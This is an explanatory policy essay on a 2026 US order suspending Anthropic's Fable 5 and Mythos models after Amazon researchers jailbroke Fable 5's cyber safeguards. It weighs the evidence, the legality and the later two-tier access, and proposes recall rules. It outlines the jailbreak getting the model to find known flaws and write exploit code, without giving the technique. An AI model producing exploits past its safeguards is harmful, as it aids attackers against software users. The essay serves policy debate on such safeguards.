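David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day in a post on X. His account was second-hand, presented as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that officials then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. The administration imposed the controls "reluctantly", Sacks said, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. An unnamed White House official similarly told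 Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate.

The argument behind the order can be put in four steps:

1. Mythos is too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards.
2. Fable 5 is Mythos with safeguards.
3. The safeguards have failed.
4. Therefore Fable 5 is too dangerous to release to the public.

Anthropic could hardly dispute the first two steps, since it had announced both itself. The timing also helped the government's case, because if friendly researchers could get past a safeguard within days, a foreign intelligence service might already have done so. Because Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's servers, the government could stop its use at once and allow it again later, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

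Some people outside the government sympathised with it for a different reason. A commenter in the online discussion *American government takes down Claude Fable* criticised the procedure but said that Anthropic hadn't shown its safeguards to be reliable, and hoped that companies would now have to prove that their safeguards work. This demand reflects Sachs's view of precaution. It is reasonable if proof means good evidence that a jailbreak won't unlock the most dangerous abilities, but no company could prove that its safeguards will never fail.

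### The reply from Anthropic and security specialists

Anthropic disputed the third step. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

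A safeguard had failed, but "the safeguards have failed" could mean either that someone got Fable 5 to do one task it should have refused or that someone could now use it as if it were Mythos. The public evidence supports only the first meaning, which is not enough to justify the conclusion.

Security specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Its signatories wrote that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". OpenAI's Daybreak, which the order didn't cover, offered similar abilities. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the 2013 controls on intrusion software, read the research and said the model had only done what defenders need it to do every day.

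This is fairly strong evidence, though none of it is fully independent. Anthropic wanted its product back and ran the comparison itself. Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, and the people who signed the letter use such models in their work. The comparison also covers only what the researchers reported. A demonstration shows the least that a jailbreak can do, so someone might have been able to get more out of Fable 5 even though a weaker model matched the demonstration. But the government never published evidence that anyone had.

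Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the jailbreak unlocks. If this one had unlocked all of Mythos's hacking ability, even a fairly small chance of a wave of attacks could have justified 19 days without Fable 5. If attackers could do nearly as well with GPT-5.5, the shutdown might have done more harm than it prevented, even if the attacks were certain.

Anthropic also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. Andrew Reddie, the Berkeley researcher who criticised official uses of "weaponization", likewise thinks perfect safeguards aren't possible for now. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he recommends combining several imperfect defences, such as filters, monitoring and checks on users. The lack of perfect safeguards is a good reason not to recall a model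 over just any jailbreak, but it is not a good objection to a recall over one that unlocks much of what the safeguards are meant to block.

Anthropic has proposed telling the two apart by scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale would help officials decide how urgent a jailbreak is, but it leaves out how much a fix would hinder defenders, which mattered in July.

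### An order that didn't fit the threat

Even if the government's account of the jailbreak is accurate, the jailbreak doesn't explain two parts of the order. The order restricted Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the abilities that Fable 5's filters were meant to block. It also restricted access by nationality, which on paper left American criminals free to use the model.

In the letter, Lutnick gave a different reason. He said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear would explain why the restrictions included Mythos 5, but not why they cut off allies. Organisations in more than 15 countries had joined Glasswing only ten days earlier, and some supplied power, water or healthcare.

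Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the order was legal. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while his order covered nearly all foreigners. American export law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights. Officials had previously treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, partly on these grounds.

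Reddie points out that export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models, because nobody can contain them once they are public. The controls did apply to a model that its developer could switch off in an evening.

The government reversed the order within three weeks, but some of its effects will last longer. Foreign companies and governments learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as saying that a country in this position "can be unplugged overnight". Some of these companies and governments may choose Chinese open models instead, which would leave American officials with less control. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) concludes that this kind of damage "cannot be undone".

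On the public evidence, the order was not justified. The jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, nobody had reported any harm, and asking OpenAI and Anthropic for better filters would have been far less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown. Secret evidence could change this judgement, especially if a hostile government had obtained Mythos.

### Anthropic's warnings as evidence against it

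In April, Anthropic warned that if abilities like those of Mythos spread to careless developers, the consequences for public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave this as the reason only selected organisations could have the model. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei published an essay in which he called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the risks from advanced AI and asked for mandatory testing by outsiders.

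The government then used the same danger to justify a restriction that Anthropic opposed. Sacks wrote that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering."

Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue in any court case that giving people access to a model amounts to exporting it, because users can collect large numbers of its answers and train a copy on them. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way.

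Anthropic's position was nonetheless consistent. The company had said that Mythos was dangerous without safeguards, and it could believe this while denying that one narrow jailbreak had removed those safeguards. It had also asked for a law with clear procedures, and in its reply to the order it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But a company can't control how others use its public warnings. The warning that a model could do great damage may be a reason to fund repairs, check users or shut the model down, depending on other facts, and officials who quote the warning still have to supply those facts.

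The episode may also lead other developers to say less about the dangers of their models. Anthropic published frightening claims about its model and lost the model for 19 days, whereas OpenAI said less about Daybreak and kept it. If companies conclude that candour makes restrictions more likely, regulators will learn about dangers later than they do now.

### What is known and what stayed secret

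Bloomberg published the text of Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Both sides agree that Amazon found a jailbreak. Most of the evidence about how serious the jailbreak was comes from Anthropic and from people Anthropic showed the research to.

The government's reasons are much less clear. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three rival explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people attributed the order to the jailbreak. Others said Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version without the White House's permission. Others saw it as part of a feud that began when Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any link to the feud.

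The news site Semafor reported a fourth explanation, that officials suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, the order had a much better justification than the one Sacks gave. But nobody outside the government can check it, and an official who wanted to punish a company could make the same claim.

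It is also unclear how the government weighed the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department how it had evaluated the models and what distinguished them from others (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The letter restoring some users' access to Mythos 5 mentions that Anthropic had made commitments about future releases but gives no details about them (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

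### The return in July

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who kept trying could still get past it eventually, but Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help them, and someone who sets off the classifier dozens of times is easy to notice.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this kind of work all day and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers could go on using other models. The biology filter was also oversensitive, and she mocks it for reacting to a question about flatulence in bees.

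Moussouris goes too far when she says that flaws in software are dangerous and a model's abilities are not. A flaw does no harm until someone finds it, so a tool that finds flaws can add to the danger even though it didn't create them. But her complaint about the new classifier is hard to answer, because Anthropic itself described the behaviour the classifier blocks as routine defensive work. If so, the classifier took something useful from honest users while barely hindering attackers. It may have been worth accepting to end the shutdown, but there is little public evidence that it made anyone safer.

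Filters are at least easy to adjust. Anthropic has since revised its biology filters and says they now block far fewer harmless questions. Foreign members of Glasswing were worse off, because on 1 July the government still allowed only approved American organisations to use Mythos 5.

### Two tiers in November

Anthropic kept the arrangement for its later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Anybody can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

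On a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 61.7%, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, scored 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5, an ordinary product, had therefore overtaken the restricted Mythos 5.1 in two months, so it made little sense to restrict only the Mythos models. Since October, Anthropic has had three levels of access for security professionals, which also cover Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

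The added risk is harder to judge than it was in April. Since attackers can download a model about as good as Mythos 5, withholding Mythos 5.2 denies them only the improvement since June. That improvement could still help them find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. But the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used weaker models and exploited old weaknesses, so they would probably have done much the same damage if Mythos 5.2 had never existed.

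Some of those attackers used illegally resold access to commercial models. Checks on users could reduce this documented harm if companies keep monitoring accounts after approving them. The restrictions also hinder defenders less than they did in April, because a security team that Anthropic didn't choose can now apply. A small charity with no security staff probably won't, and will have to accept weaker answers when the filters block its requests.

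The two-tier arrangement is therefore a defensible limit on access, and Anthropic can loosen it as similar abilities become common. Anthropic should loosen it if the filters keep hindering defenders more than attackers.

### Proposals for the next emergency

The order changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is very critical of President Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, and wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge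 restrictions in court.

The Atlantic Council's essay proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use: which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a problem has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. A classified process now determines which models the government's voluntary framework covers. The essay accepts that some technical details must stay secret, which answers the worry that published tests would help attackers. But a fixed notice period could be dangerous, because people who heard about a universal jailbreak would rush to use it before the shutdown, so in an emergency a company may need to comply first and appeal afterwards.

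The essay also proposes separating the agency that judges a model from the one that restricts it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests advanced models, would have to issue a written finding before the Commerce Department could act. This would make it harder to use export controls in a feud. But the center lacks money and a confirmed director, and companies may stop telling it about problems if their reports can lead to a shutdown. The essay therefore recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer.

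Its boldest proposal would require the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before ordering a company to suspend a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

Under the 48-hour rule, Congress would have had the evidence by 14 June, when in fact its members were still asking for it on 18 June. The expiry date would have made no difference, because the government withdrew the controls after 18 days. In a longer dispute, it would prevent officials from keeping a model offline indefinitely while they bargained.

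According to the essay, the restriction on Fable 5 might still have happened under these rules. This is doubtful because nobody has publicly identified any harm from the model, let alone broad and continuing harm. Requiring such harm would have prevented a bad decision in this case, but it would also prevent good decisions in others.

Suppose testers discover a jailbreak that unlocks all of a model's capabilities in biology, and the model gives people with basic training a complete and correct plan for making a dangerous virus. No other available model can do this. Nobody is ill, so the government can't find any ongoing harm and has to leave the model running. By the time an epidemic allows the government to make that finding, the people responsible will have had the plan for months, and switching off the model won't take it away from them.

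The standard suits hacking better, because many attacks do limited damage and become visible quickly, so a government that waits can still prevent most of the harm. But waiting would be reckless if a model could shut down a power grid.

A better rule would allow a second kind of finding for threats of catastrophe. Officials would have to show in writing that the model can do the dangerous thing, that the jailbreak gives people that ability, and that people couldn't easily get it elsewhere. Officials can test all of this before anyone is hurt. The imagined biology jailbreak would meet this standard, but on the public evidence Amazon's jailbreak would not, because weaker models could do the same things.

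Officials might call every threat catastrophic to avoid the stricter test, so a court or an independent body would need to see the evidence soon after the order, in private if necessary. The renewal rule should also change to let the government extend the order by showing that the original danger remains. If a company takes 45 days to fix a real danger, there may be nothing new to report on day 30.
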